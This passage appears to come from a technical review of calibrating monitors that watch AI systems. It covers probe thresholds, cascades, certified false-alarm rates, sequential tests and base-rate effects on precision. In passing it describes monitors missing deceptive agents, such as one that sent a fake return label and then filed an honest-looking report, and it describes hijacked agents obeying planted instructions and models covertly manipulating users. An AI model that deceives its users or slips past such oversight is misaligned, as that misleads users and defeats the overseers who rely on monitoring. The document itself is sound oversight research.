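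These comparisons are less certain than they sound, because the 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap. Kramár and colleagues also train each probe from 100 random starting points and keep the one that does best on the validation data, which they also use to choose thresholds. Another 100 starting points might produce a noticeably better or worse probe, so the cascade's results are uncertain too. The large saving in cost is much better supported than the small gain in accuracy.

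They choose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. With one dataset of each kind, it would be

(50 × false-positive rate on ordinary traffic + 5 × share of attacks missed + 2 × false-positive rate on hard benign cases) / 57

In the weighted error used to choose a threshold, one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on hard benign cases. Suppose a strict threshold flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5% of hard benign ones, and misses 30% of attacks. A looser threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 10% of hard benign ones, and misses 20% of attacks. The strict threshold's weighted error is 2.9% and the looser one's is 2.5%, so the looser one would be chosen. On 10 million ordinary prompts a day, it would raise 50,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Even a weight of 50 on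 ordinary false positives therefore doesn't enforce a false-positive budget. Kramár and colleagues also tried a measure with hard limits on the false-positive rate, but found its sudden jumps too confusing.

The weights reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, weighting the false-positive rate 10 times as heavily as the miss rate would mean treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The weight of 2 for hard benign cases probably has little effect on the threshold, because the paper lists no such cases in its validation data, but it does matter when the same formula ranks the finished classifiers on the test data.

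The results depend heavily on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues originally set it to 1. With that weight, the type of probe they later selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weights. But it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% instead of 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. They raised the weight to 5 because so many attacks were getting through.

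McKenzie and colleagues also escalated a middle band of cases. Their cascade ranked cases by the probe's score, sent those nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the cascade did as well by escalating 40% of cases as the model did alone on all of them. Even a model that was worse than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two made different errors. These results were measured by AUROC, so they may not hold at a strict threshold.

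Centering the second check on the median also depends on the test data, half of which was high-stakes. In such data the median lies roughly where the two groups meet, so the cases around it are the doubtful ones. On a service where one episode in 1,000 is bad, the median episode is ordinary. A cascade that rechecked the middle 10% of scores would use its computation on harmless traffic and leave the highest scores, including nearly all the potential alarms, without a second check. An operator would have to recheck the scores near the alarm threshold instead.

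### Misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model

Both companies' systems look for people who misuse a model. Developers have plenty of examples of misuse because they can pay people to attack the system or ask security experts to write harmful requests. Examples of a model pursuing its own aims against its user's wishes are much scarcer, and those researchers produce in experiments may not resemble what would happen in deployment. Success against misuse may therefore be weak evidence that these systems would catch misalignment that arises late in a deployment.

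The objection applies less to false alarms than to detection. Benign traffic is plentiful whatever the probe is looking for, so an operator needs no real cases of misalignment to measure how often a misalignment probe escalates and how often the classifier agrees. But hardly any cases of misalignment are known, so nobody can set the probe's threshold by requiring it to catch the vast majority of them.

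Artificial examples might fill part of the gap. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained Anthropic's first generation of classifiers on text that a language model generated from written rules about what is and isn't harmful. They suggest that new rules could extend the method to misalignment, but their experiments cover only weapons. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 artificial examples and reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on very different test data, most of it written by people. Adding 32 examples from the probe's intended setting raised the AUROC to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

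That is encouraging for artificial data in general, but high-stakes conversations are common in ordinary text, so a model has had many chances to learn what they look like. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues leave open whether a misaligned model carrying out a deceptive plan would represent those moments as high-stakes.

The second check may also be worse at catching deception. A request for help with a weapon is usually visible in the text. But the agent that emailed a fake return label wrote a final report that looked honest, and a classifier would have needed to see the earlier steps of the episode to catch the lie. If the classifier confirmed 30% of the deceptive episodes that the probe flagged, instead of 90%, the example cascade's detection rate would fall from 85.5% to 28.5%.

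Giving the classifier the whole trajectory takes more compute, and longer episodes are also more likely to be escalated, because Anthropic's percentages are per exchange. If an agent's episode had 50 exchanges and flags were independent, a probe that escalated 5.5% of exchanges would escalate at least one in 94% of episodes. A system that refused 0.05% of exchanges would interrupt about 2.5% of episodes, or roughly 250,000 a day on the hypothetical service. Both figures would be lower if flags clustered in the same episodes.

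## The case for certifying a false-alarm rate for the whole episode

An operator can set a limit on the probability that a benign episode triggers any false alarm, then choose a threshold that provably keeps it within that limit. The operator then doesn't have to work out how errors per token or per exchange add up. The proof doesn't require Gaussian scores or an estimate of how many independent looks an episode contains.

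### Thresholding the worst score of each benign episode

If a monitor raises an alarm at any crossing, a benign episode has a false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. The 20,000 token scores of an episode therefore reduce to one number. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use this to set thresholds for monitors that read an agent's steps, and Gao applies it to activation probes. The procedure is short:

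1. Fix the probe and the aggregation rule, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Collect benign episodes that played no part in training.
3. Run the probe through each episode to the end and record the highest score.
4. Sort these highest scores and count down from the top to the lowest rank that the guarantee allows. The score at that rank is the threshold.
5. In deployment, raise an alarm as soon as any score exceeds it.

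Suppose an operator wants a false-positive rate of 5% per episode and records the worst score in each of 99 benign episodes. The five highest are 0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.81. The operator sets the threshold at the fifth, 0.81, so the four episodes that scored above it would have raised an alarm. If a new benign episode comes from the same source, its worst score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, which means exceeding 0.81.

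Nothing in this argument concerns the tokens inside an episode, which can depend on one another in any way. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, rely on the same fact for agents that look up documents and call tools, where a bad search result can cause a bad tool call and then a bad answer. Their proof only requires complete runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally probable. (They limit how often the system accepts a failed run, not how often it raises a false alarm.)

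The method also works for a cascade. An operator can run both stages on the calibration episodes and choose the final threshold from the combined results, without separately estimating how often the second classifier repeats the probe's mistakes.

### Control on average and control with high probability

The rule in the example is a case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for many kinds of error. If k of the n calibration episodes would raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

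(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target false-positive rate. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen episode as if it were a false alarm. The proof needs an error that can't increase as the setting becomes more cautious. False alarms meet this condition, since raising the threshold never adds one. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, with continuous scores, the average rate can't fall more than 2/(n + 1) below the target, so the method wastes little of the budget.

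But the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, and the operator has only one. To reach 0.05% by this rule, the hypothetical service needs at least 1,999 benign episodes, and with exactly 1,999, the threshold is the highest of their worst scores. There is then a 37% chance that the real false-positive rate is above 0.05%, and a 14% chance that it is above 0.1%, which would mean more than 10,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. The average is still 0.05% because other calibration sets would give lower rates.

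High-probability control addresses this directly. The operator chooses a small δ, such as 5%, and requires a threshold whose real false-positive rate exceeds α for at most a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues test both kinds of control.

The stronger guarantee needs more data, and the minimum follows from a short calculation. Let q be the score that a share α of benign episodes exceed. A threshold breaks the limit only if it is below q. The most cautious threshold the data can offer is the highest of the n worst scores, and this is below q only if all n episodes are. Each one is below q with probability 1 − α, so if the episodes are independent, all of them are with probability (1 − α)^n. This must be no more than δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives

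n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Target rate per episode | False alarms per day on the hypothetical service | Benign episodes needed, on average | Benign episodes needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1,999 | 5,990 |
| 8 in 10 million | 8 | about 1.25 million | about 3.7 million |

For small target false-alarm rates α, the minimum number of independent benign units needed for 95% confidence is close to 3/α. With fewer units, no finite threshold qualifies and the monitor can never raise an alarm. This happened to Gao on a benchmark of web tasks, which supplied 23 units. A 5% target needed 59, and a 10% target needed 29. Gao reported that the monitor had abstained, rather than reporting a false-positive rate of zero, which would have been accurate but misleading.

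An operator with only the minimum 5,990 benign episodes gets a valid threshold, but it is stricter than necessary, which reduces detections. That threshold is the highest of the episodes' worst scores, and its false-positive rate averages about 0.017%, a third of the budget. With 60,000 benign episodes, the threshold can drop to the 21st highest score, for an average of 0.035%. Gao's experiments showed the same effect at a 5% target. With 69 benign units, the threshold had to be the highest score, but with 372 it could be the 12th highest.

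Sadhuka and colleagues set a harder target, which is to keep the total chance of a false alarm, including the chance that calibration went wrong, within the limit. They therefore allocate 90% of the limit to α and 10% to δ. With a limit of 0.05%, this takes about 22,000 benign episodes. None of these numbers is large for a service that handles 10 million episodes a day, since even 3.7 million is about nine hours of traffic.

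Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how the two kinds of control differ in practice in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained probes on the activations of robot-control models to predict when a robot was about to fail. Worst-score calibration produced a threshold in all 14 training runs, but it met the false-alarm target on familiar tasks in only 57–71% of them. An average guarantee allows this, because individual runs can exceed the target. Their own method certifies both a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum early-detection rate, at 90% confidence. It gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In every run where it gave one, both limits held on familiar tasks.

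Certifying detection requires bad episodes as well as benign ones. By the same formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence of catching at least 80% of bad episodes needs 14 or more independent examples that resemble what the monitor will face. Such examples are easy to collect for a robot that drops things, but known cases of late-arising misalignment are so scarce that the certificate can cover only false alarms.

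### Evidence multiplied step by step

The worst score reflects only an episode's peak. It also makes the certificate depend on the lengths of the calibration episodes, since longer episodes tend to have higher peaks. In theory, sequential testing avoids both limitations.

The monitor starts each episode with evidence of 1. At every step it multiplies the evidence by a factor:

probability of this score in a bad episode / probability of this score in a benign episode

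Both probabilities take the episode's earlier scores into account. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% target and 2,000 for 0.05%.

Suppose we stop each benign episode when its evidence reaches 1/α. The factors average exactly 1 in benign episodes, so the evidence at the stopping point averages at most 1. If a share P of episodes reach 1/α, they contribute at least P/α to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So P/α ≤ 1, and P is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds for an episode of any length. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the running product as an e-process and explains that it remains valid under any stopping rule, including one that depends on the evidence so far.

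Suppose the probe's score at each step is either high or low, independently of earlier steps. The score is high with probability 10% in benign episodes and 40% in bad ones. A high score then multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low one by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. In a benign episode the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (0.6/0.9) = 1, as the proof requires.

| Step | Score | Factor | Evidence |
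|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | High | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Low | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 4 | High | 4 | 7.11 |
| 5 | High | 4 | 28.4 |

With a 5% target, the monitor raises an alarm at step 5. With a 0.05% target, it would need four more high scores in a row, bringing the evidence to about 7,300. In a bad episode with a typical mix of high and low scores, the evidence reaches 20 after about 10 steps and 2,000 after about 24. A budget a hundred times stricter therefore takes only about two and a half times as many steps, provided the misbehaviour lasts that long. Twenty low scores at the start would cut the evidence to 0.0003, and misbehaviour that began afterwards would have to raise it from there. Change-point detection addresses this problem.

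Sequential tests have controlled false alarms well on related problems. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for detecting changes in a model that grades other models. An ordinary 5% test, repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another, while an e-process did so in 3%. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) looked for compromised language-model servers. They limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, reserved half of that for calibration error, and set the alarm level at 200. They had no false alarms on their benign test streams.

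The two probabilities in the factor are unknown. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a small classifier for each step, but the estimated ratio may not average 1 in benign episodes, in which case Ville's inequality no longer gives a guarantee. When they tried a variant of the 1/α rule with estimated ratios, its false-alarm rate exceeded the target on several datasets. They instead treat the evidence as an ordinary score, record its highest value in each benign calibration episode, and set the threshold from those maxima. This restores the guarantee only for episodes like those in the calibration set, so it no longer covers episodes of arbitrary length.

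### A single threshold against E-valuator

The value of the extra machinery is disputed. Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions, counting an episode as bad if its final answer was wrong. It stayed within its false-alarm target throughout. With a 40% target on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, it caught 78% of the wrong answers and flagged 31% of the right ones. A plain worst-score threshold on the same scores caught only 36% of the wrong answers, but it also flagged only 12% of the right ones.

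Schirmer and colleagues ran their own comparison and found the plain threshold competitive. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B solved mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, getting 90% and 26% right, and a separate model scored each step of their solutions. The comparison also used two sets of harmful exchanges. The first contained conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored these after each turn. The second was the FineHarm dataset, which a small model trained for that purpose scored token by token.

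Every method kept false alarms within target except the version of E-valuator that relies on the 1/α rule, which exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. That version also caught the most wrong answers at strict targets, but it did so by raising more false alarms than its targets allowed. The calibrated version of E-valuator and the plain threshold with high-probability control caught about the same share of wrong answers. On the harmful exchanges, calibrated E-valuator did better on the conversations and the plain threshold did better on FineHarm.

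The methods differed most clearly in delay. On the mathematics problems, the plain threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while E-valuator flagged them much later. Sadhuka and colleagues had found instead that E-valuator stopped bad episodes sooner. The results may differ because Schirmer and colleagues measure delay only on the episodes a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late looks slower. The studies also used different scores. The scoring model that Sadhuka and colleagues used on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.69, and accumulating evidence may help more when each score carries little information.

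Better scores made a larger difference than a better rule. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but stayed below 80% on the conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the separate scoring model with the probabilities Mistral gave to its own tokens, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. At a target of about 30%, detection fell from above 90% to around 50%. This is a reason for caution about internal signals that are so easy to obtain, but not strong evidence against probes, because nobody had trained the token probabilities to reveal errors.

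Gao's results are more relevant to probes. At a certified 5% false-positive target, a monitor that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% of high-stakes inputs. On requests absent from the training data, a similar monitor caught 71% of those a model was about to refuse. The actual false-positive rates were 0.7% and 2.1%, so the thresholds left much of the budget unused.

All of these targets are far too loose for a large service. Schirmer and colleagues tested targets from 5% to 50%, Podolinsky and colleagues from 10% to 50%, and Gao 5% and 10%. Even 5% is a hundred times the hypothetical service's budget of 0.05%. The mathematics is still valid at that budget, but these experiments don't show how much misbehaviour a monitor would still catch. The 1% limit in the server study is closer, but it applies to a different signal and a different kind of event.

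### What the certificate assumes

The calibration episodes must have the same mix of users, tasks and episode lengths as deployment, and must be processed by the same model. When these conditions weren't met, some published thresholds produced false-alarm rates far above their targets.

High-probability control also needs independent episodes, and Gao points out that exchangeability alone isn't enough. Suppose the 5,990 calibration episodes come from 599 customers who each ran ten nearly identical jobs. In the extreme case where each customer's ten episodes have the same worst score, the operator effectively has 599 observations. The chance that the threshold's false-alarm rate exceeds the 0.05% limit is then 74% instead of 5%, and the lowest rate the operator can certify is about 0.5%. Taking one episode from each customer would avoid the problem, but collecting the data would take longer.

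The monitor must be finalized before calibration begins. Google DeepMind trains 100 probes and keeps the one that performs best on the same data it uses to set the threshold. This would invalidate a certificate, because the chosen probe may have performed well due to quirks in that data. Setting the threshold on a separate calibration set, used only once, solves this.

The labels must also be right, but reviewers don't have to check every episode. The threshold depends only on the highest scores, so they can start with the highest-scoring episode and work down until they have confirmed enough benign episodes to set the threshold. At ten minutes each, reviewing every episode would take about 1,000 hours for 5,990 episodes and more than 600,000 hours for 3.7 million. If reviewers mistake a bad episode near the top for a benign one, the threshold will be too high, so the monitor will stay within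 its false-alarm budget but catch fewer bad episodes.

The opposite mistake, discarding harmless episodes as bad, is worse for the budget. The highest-scoring harmless episodes are the ones that most resemble the target, so a reviewer may well discard some of them. If reviewers wrongly removed the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless episodes, the certificate would cover only the rest. The hypothetical service could then have up to about 15,000 false alarms a day with a threshold certified for 5,000.

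## The case that rare misbehaviour makes most alarms false

A certified false-positive rate limits the share of benign episodes that set off an alarm, but most alarms can still be false if bad episodes are rare. Suppose one in a million episodes on the hypothetical service is bad, or ten a day, and the monitor detects 80% of them. It would then raise 8 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones a day, a precision of 0.16%.

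### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Of N episodes, πN are bad, and the monitor flags πNd of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags (1 − π)Nf of those. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Dividing true alarms by false ones gives another version:

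true alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × d/f

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which also describes the stages of a cascade. For this monitor it is 0.8/0.0005, so an alarm is 1,600 times as likely in a bad episode as in a benign one. But benign episodes outnumber bad ones by a million to one, so there are 625 false alarms for every true one.

The ratio of true to false alarms depends equally on the detection rate and the false-positive rate, but the false-positive rate has much more room to improve. Raising detection from 80% to 100% multiplies the ratio by only 1.25, while a thousandfold fall in the false-positive rate, which is possible in principle, would multiply it by 1,000.

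| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision at 80% detection | Precision at 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.0005% | 50 | 14% | 17% |
| 8 in 10 million | 8 | 50% | 56% |

Half the alarms are true when the rate of true alarms, πd, equals the rate of false alarms, (1 − π)f. Because π is tiny, this happens when the false-positive rate f is about πd, which here is 8 in 10 million.

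Even that assumes the monitor still detects 80% of bad episodes at the stricter threshold, which it probably wouldn't. In the earlier example of a single misbehaving token among independent Gaussian ones, the monitor caught 33% at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Lowering that rate to 8 in 10 million means raising the threshold from 5.45 to 6.5 standard deviations. The monitor then catches 7%, so precision is only about 8%. Raising the threshold to 7 brings precision close to half, but the monitor then catches only 2% of bad episodes, or one every four or five days.

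### Intrusion detection since 2000

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. It uses the example of a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the software flags one harmless record in 100,000 and detects every intrusion, 66% of its alarms are true. If it detects only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still true. But if it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true, even with perfect detection.

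At that last setting the site has only 100 false alarms a day, which an officer could in theory investigate. Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep investigating them when 98 alarms in 100 were false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits what intrusion detection can do.

He also compared this standard with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He wrote that nobody had yet proved that the standard could not be met, and he acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption.

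Later researchers accept the arithmetic but have drawn different conclusions from it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, thought the field had forgotten the lesson. He took a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them. That makes about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, each shift needs about 37,000 analysts. Counting alarms by packet makes this an extreme case, and Erbacher says counting by session would be less of a problem. He wants researchers to study false positives as closely as they study detected attacks, to learn which false positives an operator could filter out.

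Erbacher also found papers that used "false alarm rate" for different quantities, including the share of alarms that are false. On the hypothetical service, the false-positive rate is 0.05% and the share of alarms that are false is 99.84%, so anyone who confuses the two will badly misjudge the monitor.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models for detecting malicious commands, which produced far more false positives than their developers had expected. The developers attributed this to the base rate, citing Axelsson, but advised against tightening the models much further because they thought it better for analysts to sift through false alarms than to miss an attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes using policies based on waiting times to decide how to respond to signals. These policies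 are meant to avoid both the expense of acting on every signal and the practice of ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

The same problem occurs outside computer security. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the argument to scores that courts use to predict violence and notes that the major validation studies usually report AUROC but rarely report precision at the thresholds in use.

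### Tests on language models in 2026

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studied what it calls hidden intentions, where a model's answer covertly steers the user, for example by promoting a product or exploiting the user's emotions. The researchers made two small models give such answers on some topics and ordinary answers on others, then asked larger language models to judge which answers were manipulative. The judges read the text, not activations. Judges that weren't told which kind of manipulation to look for had high average error rates. The precision figures below come from applying the formula to those averages.

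| Judge | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision if 50% are manipulative | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3% | 48% | 94% | 14% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 73% | 88% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 80% | 81% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 98% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 missed almost none. But if 1% of answers were manipulative, an alarm from o3 would be about nine times as likely to be correct as one from Claude Opus 4, because o3 flagged far fewer ordinary answers.

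Telling the judge what to look for helped, but not enough to make most of its flags correct when the behaviour is rare. In a test where half the answers were excessively cautious or moralising, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of them, and 82% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%, so only about 19% of its flags would be correct if 5% of answers were of that kind.

Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case, since the manipulation was overt and each conversation had only one exchange. But they acknowledge that some apparent false positives may have been real manipulation of a kind they hadn't planted. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the results don't show how much manipulation the judges would have caught at a strict threshold.

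In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors for agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in material the agents read. They first reviewed eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

Their own detectors read records of an agent's tool use. One combined counts of the tools with features such as the length of the run, and had an AUROC of 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new runs, it caught 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless runs. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, 1,000 sessions would produce about 15 true alerts and 188 false ones, a precision of 7.6%. If 0.1% are hijacked, precision would fall to 0.4%. A second detector caught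 only 68.2% of attacks but flagged 4.5% of harmless runs, so its precision would be 23.8% at the 2% rate.

The kind of benign traffic also matters. The test data included ordinary harmless runs and "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. The first detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary runs and 38.7% of the hard ones. If hard cases make up a share h of benign traffic, the overall false-positive rate is

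f = (1 − h) × 11.8% + h × 38.7%

| Benign traffic | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% | 7.5 |
| 27% hard cases, as in the test | 19.2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| Hard cases only | 38.7% | 3.9% | 25 |

Precision varies threefold here even though the detector, threshold and base rate stay the same. The effect could be larger for the probe that Google DeepMind tested, which flagged legitimate security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

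Abbasi and colleagues found an even larger difference when they tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 87–88% of attacks on both datasets, but it flagged 3.8% of benign runs on one and 31.3% on the other. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 32% on the first dataset and 5.4% on the second.

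An operator can reduce this dependence by setting a separate limit for each kind of traffic, an option that Gao raises. If the false-positive rate stays below 0.05% on every kind, it also stays below 0.05% on any mixture of them. This requires a separate calibration set for each kind, and several of Gao's task groups were too small for that.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests language models as monitors that must predict unethical behaviour. It assumes a base rate of 8% and requires at least 75% detection and 70% precision. No model it tested met both conditions. By the formula, a monitor with 75% detection would need a false-positive rate below 2.8% to reach 70% precision, and that limit is more than fifty times the hypothetical service's budget.

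None of these tests used probes. The same formula applies whatever a monitor reads, but the likelihood ratio would differ. The ratio was about 4 for the first hijacking detector, 15 for the second and 16 for o3, and it is 1,600 for the hypothetical monitor. At a base rate of one in a million, the ratio must reach a million for half the alarms to be true. So the 2026 tests probably exaggerate the problem for well-tuned production classifiers, but their assumed base rates are also thousands of times higher than one in a million.

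### When a low precision is worth paying for

A precision of 0.16% sounds useless, but it only means that the operator has to check 626 alarms to catch one bad episode. If each check costs c and each catch is worth V, checking alarms pays when

precision × V > c, or precision > c / V

At ten minutes per check, each catch takes about 104 hours of work. If a check costs $10, each catch costs $6,260, which is cheap if the episode would otherwise have led to a serious theft or the loss of a company's data. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes the same point about fraud that uses faked voices and video. Many more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a call back to confirm a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

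The argument works only if the reviewer can recognise the bad episode and act before the harm is done. It also requires enough reviewers, about 100 for the hypothetical service, however valuable each catch is. A cascade would require fewer. If its classifier confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would have about 57 alarms a day, and precision would be about 13%.

Average precision is also the wrong guide for setting the threshold. Suppose a looser threshold doubled false alarms to 10,000 a day and raised detection from 80% to 85%. The operator would make about 5,000 extra checks a day and catch one more bad episode every two days. Each additional catch would therefore take about 10,000 checks, even though the average across all alarms would be about 1,200 checks per catch. *Removable Defects* (2026) derives the best rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, with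 a threshold that depends on how much a false alarm wastes compared with how much harm a miss does. The threshold should therefore become more lenient as the stakes rise.

Low precision is much harder to accept when an alarm interferes with the work. If acting on a true alarm gains g and acting on a false one loses l, the break-even precision is

l / (l + g)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a true alarm does good, at least half the alarms must be true for the monitor to break even. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates break-even points for monitors that tell a model to reconsider a step in its reasoning. When the step was correct, rethinking it left 84% of one model's solutions correct but only 53% of another's. A monitor for the second model would need a larger share of its alarms to be true, unless that model also gained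 more from true alarms.

In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor stopped and reset a robot that seemed to be failing. Its threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor was worse than never intervening, by the equivalent of about 0.08 extra resets for each completed task.

### Checking only risky moments

An operator can also raise the base rate by monitoring only episodes that involve risky actions. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting some checks to high-value decisions, such as a request to transfer money. Suppose 1% of episodes on the hypothetical service involve a risky action, such as a payment or a change to who can access a system, and these include 8 of the 10 daily bad episodes. The monitor then covers 100,000 episodes a day, with a base rate of 8 in 100,000. At the same error rates, it gives about 6.4 true alarms and 50 false ones a day, so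 precision rises from 0.16% to 11%.

Two bad episodes a day then go unmonitored, and misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated may well happen outside the moments an operator listed. The gain could also be smaller than it looks, because benign episodes with risky actions resemble bad ones more than the average episode does. If the monitor flagged them ten times as often, there would be 500 false alarms and precision would be 1.3%, which is still eight times better than before. The operator could instead keep the budget of 5,000 false alarms and use a much looser threshold on the risky episodes, which would catch more of the bad ones.

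### Why precision needs a range

Nobody knows the base rate of misalignment in deployed models. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes measures of intrusion detection that take account of the base rate and of costs, but notes that they may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are. When bad episodes are rare, precision is roughly πd/f, so a tenfold error in the base rate produces a tenfold error in precision. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the hypothetical service, at 80% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the range is very wide:

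| Base rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | 5,000 | 0.016% |
| 1 in a million | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 4,995 | 62% |

If misalignment arose late in a deployment and spread through many running copies of a model, as Redwood Research fears, the base rate could rise from the value in the second row to the value in the last. Most alarms would then be true, provided the monitor still detected the behaviour. The case that most alarms are false is therefore weaker for widespread failures, which would do the most damage, than for isolated bad episodes.

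Measuring the base rate directly is impractical when it is this low. An operator who checked 3 million randomly chosen episodes and found none bad could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, but at ten minutes each this would take 500,000 hours. Checking alarms is far quicker. If all 5,000 of one day's alarms were false, the operator could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 4 in 10 million, assuming the monitor detects 80% of bad episodes. For late-arising misalignment the detection rate is a guess, and if it is only 8%, the limit is ten times higher.

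The operator can still work out how common bad episodes would have to be for the monitor to be worth running. Combining πd/f with the break-even precision c/V gives

π ≈ (c / V) × (f / d)

If checking an alarm costs $10 and catching real misbehaviour is worth $100,000, checking breaks even at a base rate of about 1 in 16 million. An operator who doesn't know whether the true rate is one in a million or one in 100,000 can still conclude that checking the alarms is worth the money, because both rates are well above the break-even rate.

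## Does combining scores over an episode stop false alarms growing with length?

Precision depends on the false-positive rate per episode, which can rise with episode length because each extra token gives the monitor another chance to be wrong. The rule for combining scores determines how many of those chances become false alarms. Some rules keep false alarms low even on inputs of 900,000 tokens, but the simplest of these misses almost every attack at that length.

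### Five rules on one series of scores

In these formulas, z₁ to zₙ are an episode's token scores before the sigmoid.

| Rule | Score for the episode |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest zₜ |
| Moving average, then maximum | the largest mₜ, where mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of w consecutive scores |
| Attention weighting | (a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ) |

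In the moving average, α is the weight of the newest score, and the weights of older scores shrink by a factor of 1 − α at every token. In attention weighting, the probe computes each positive weight aₜ from the token's activation, so it can learn how much each token should count.

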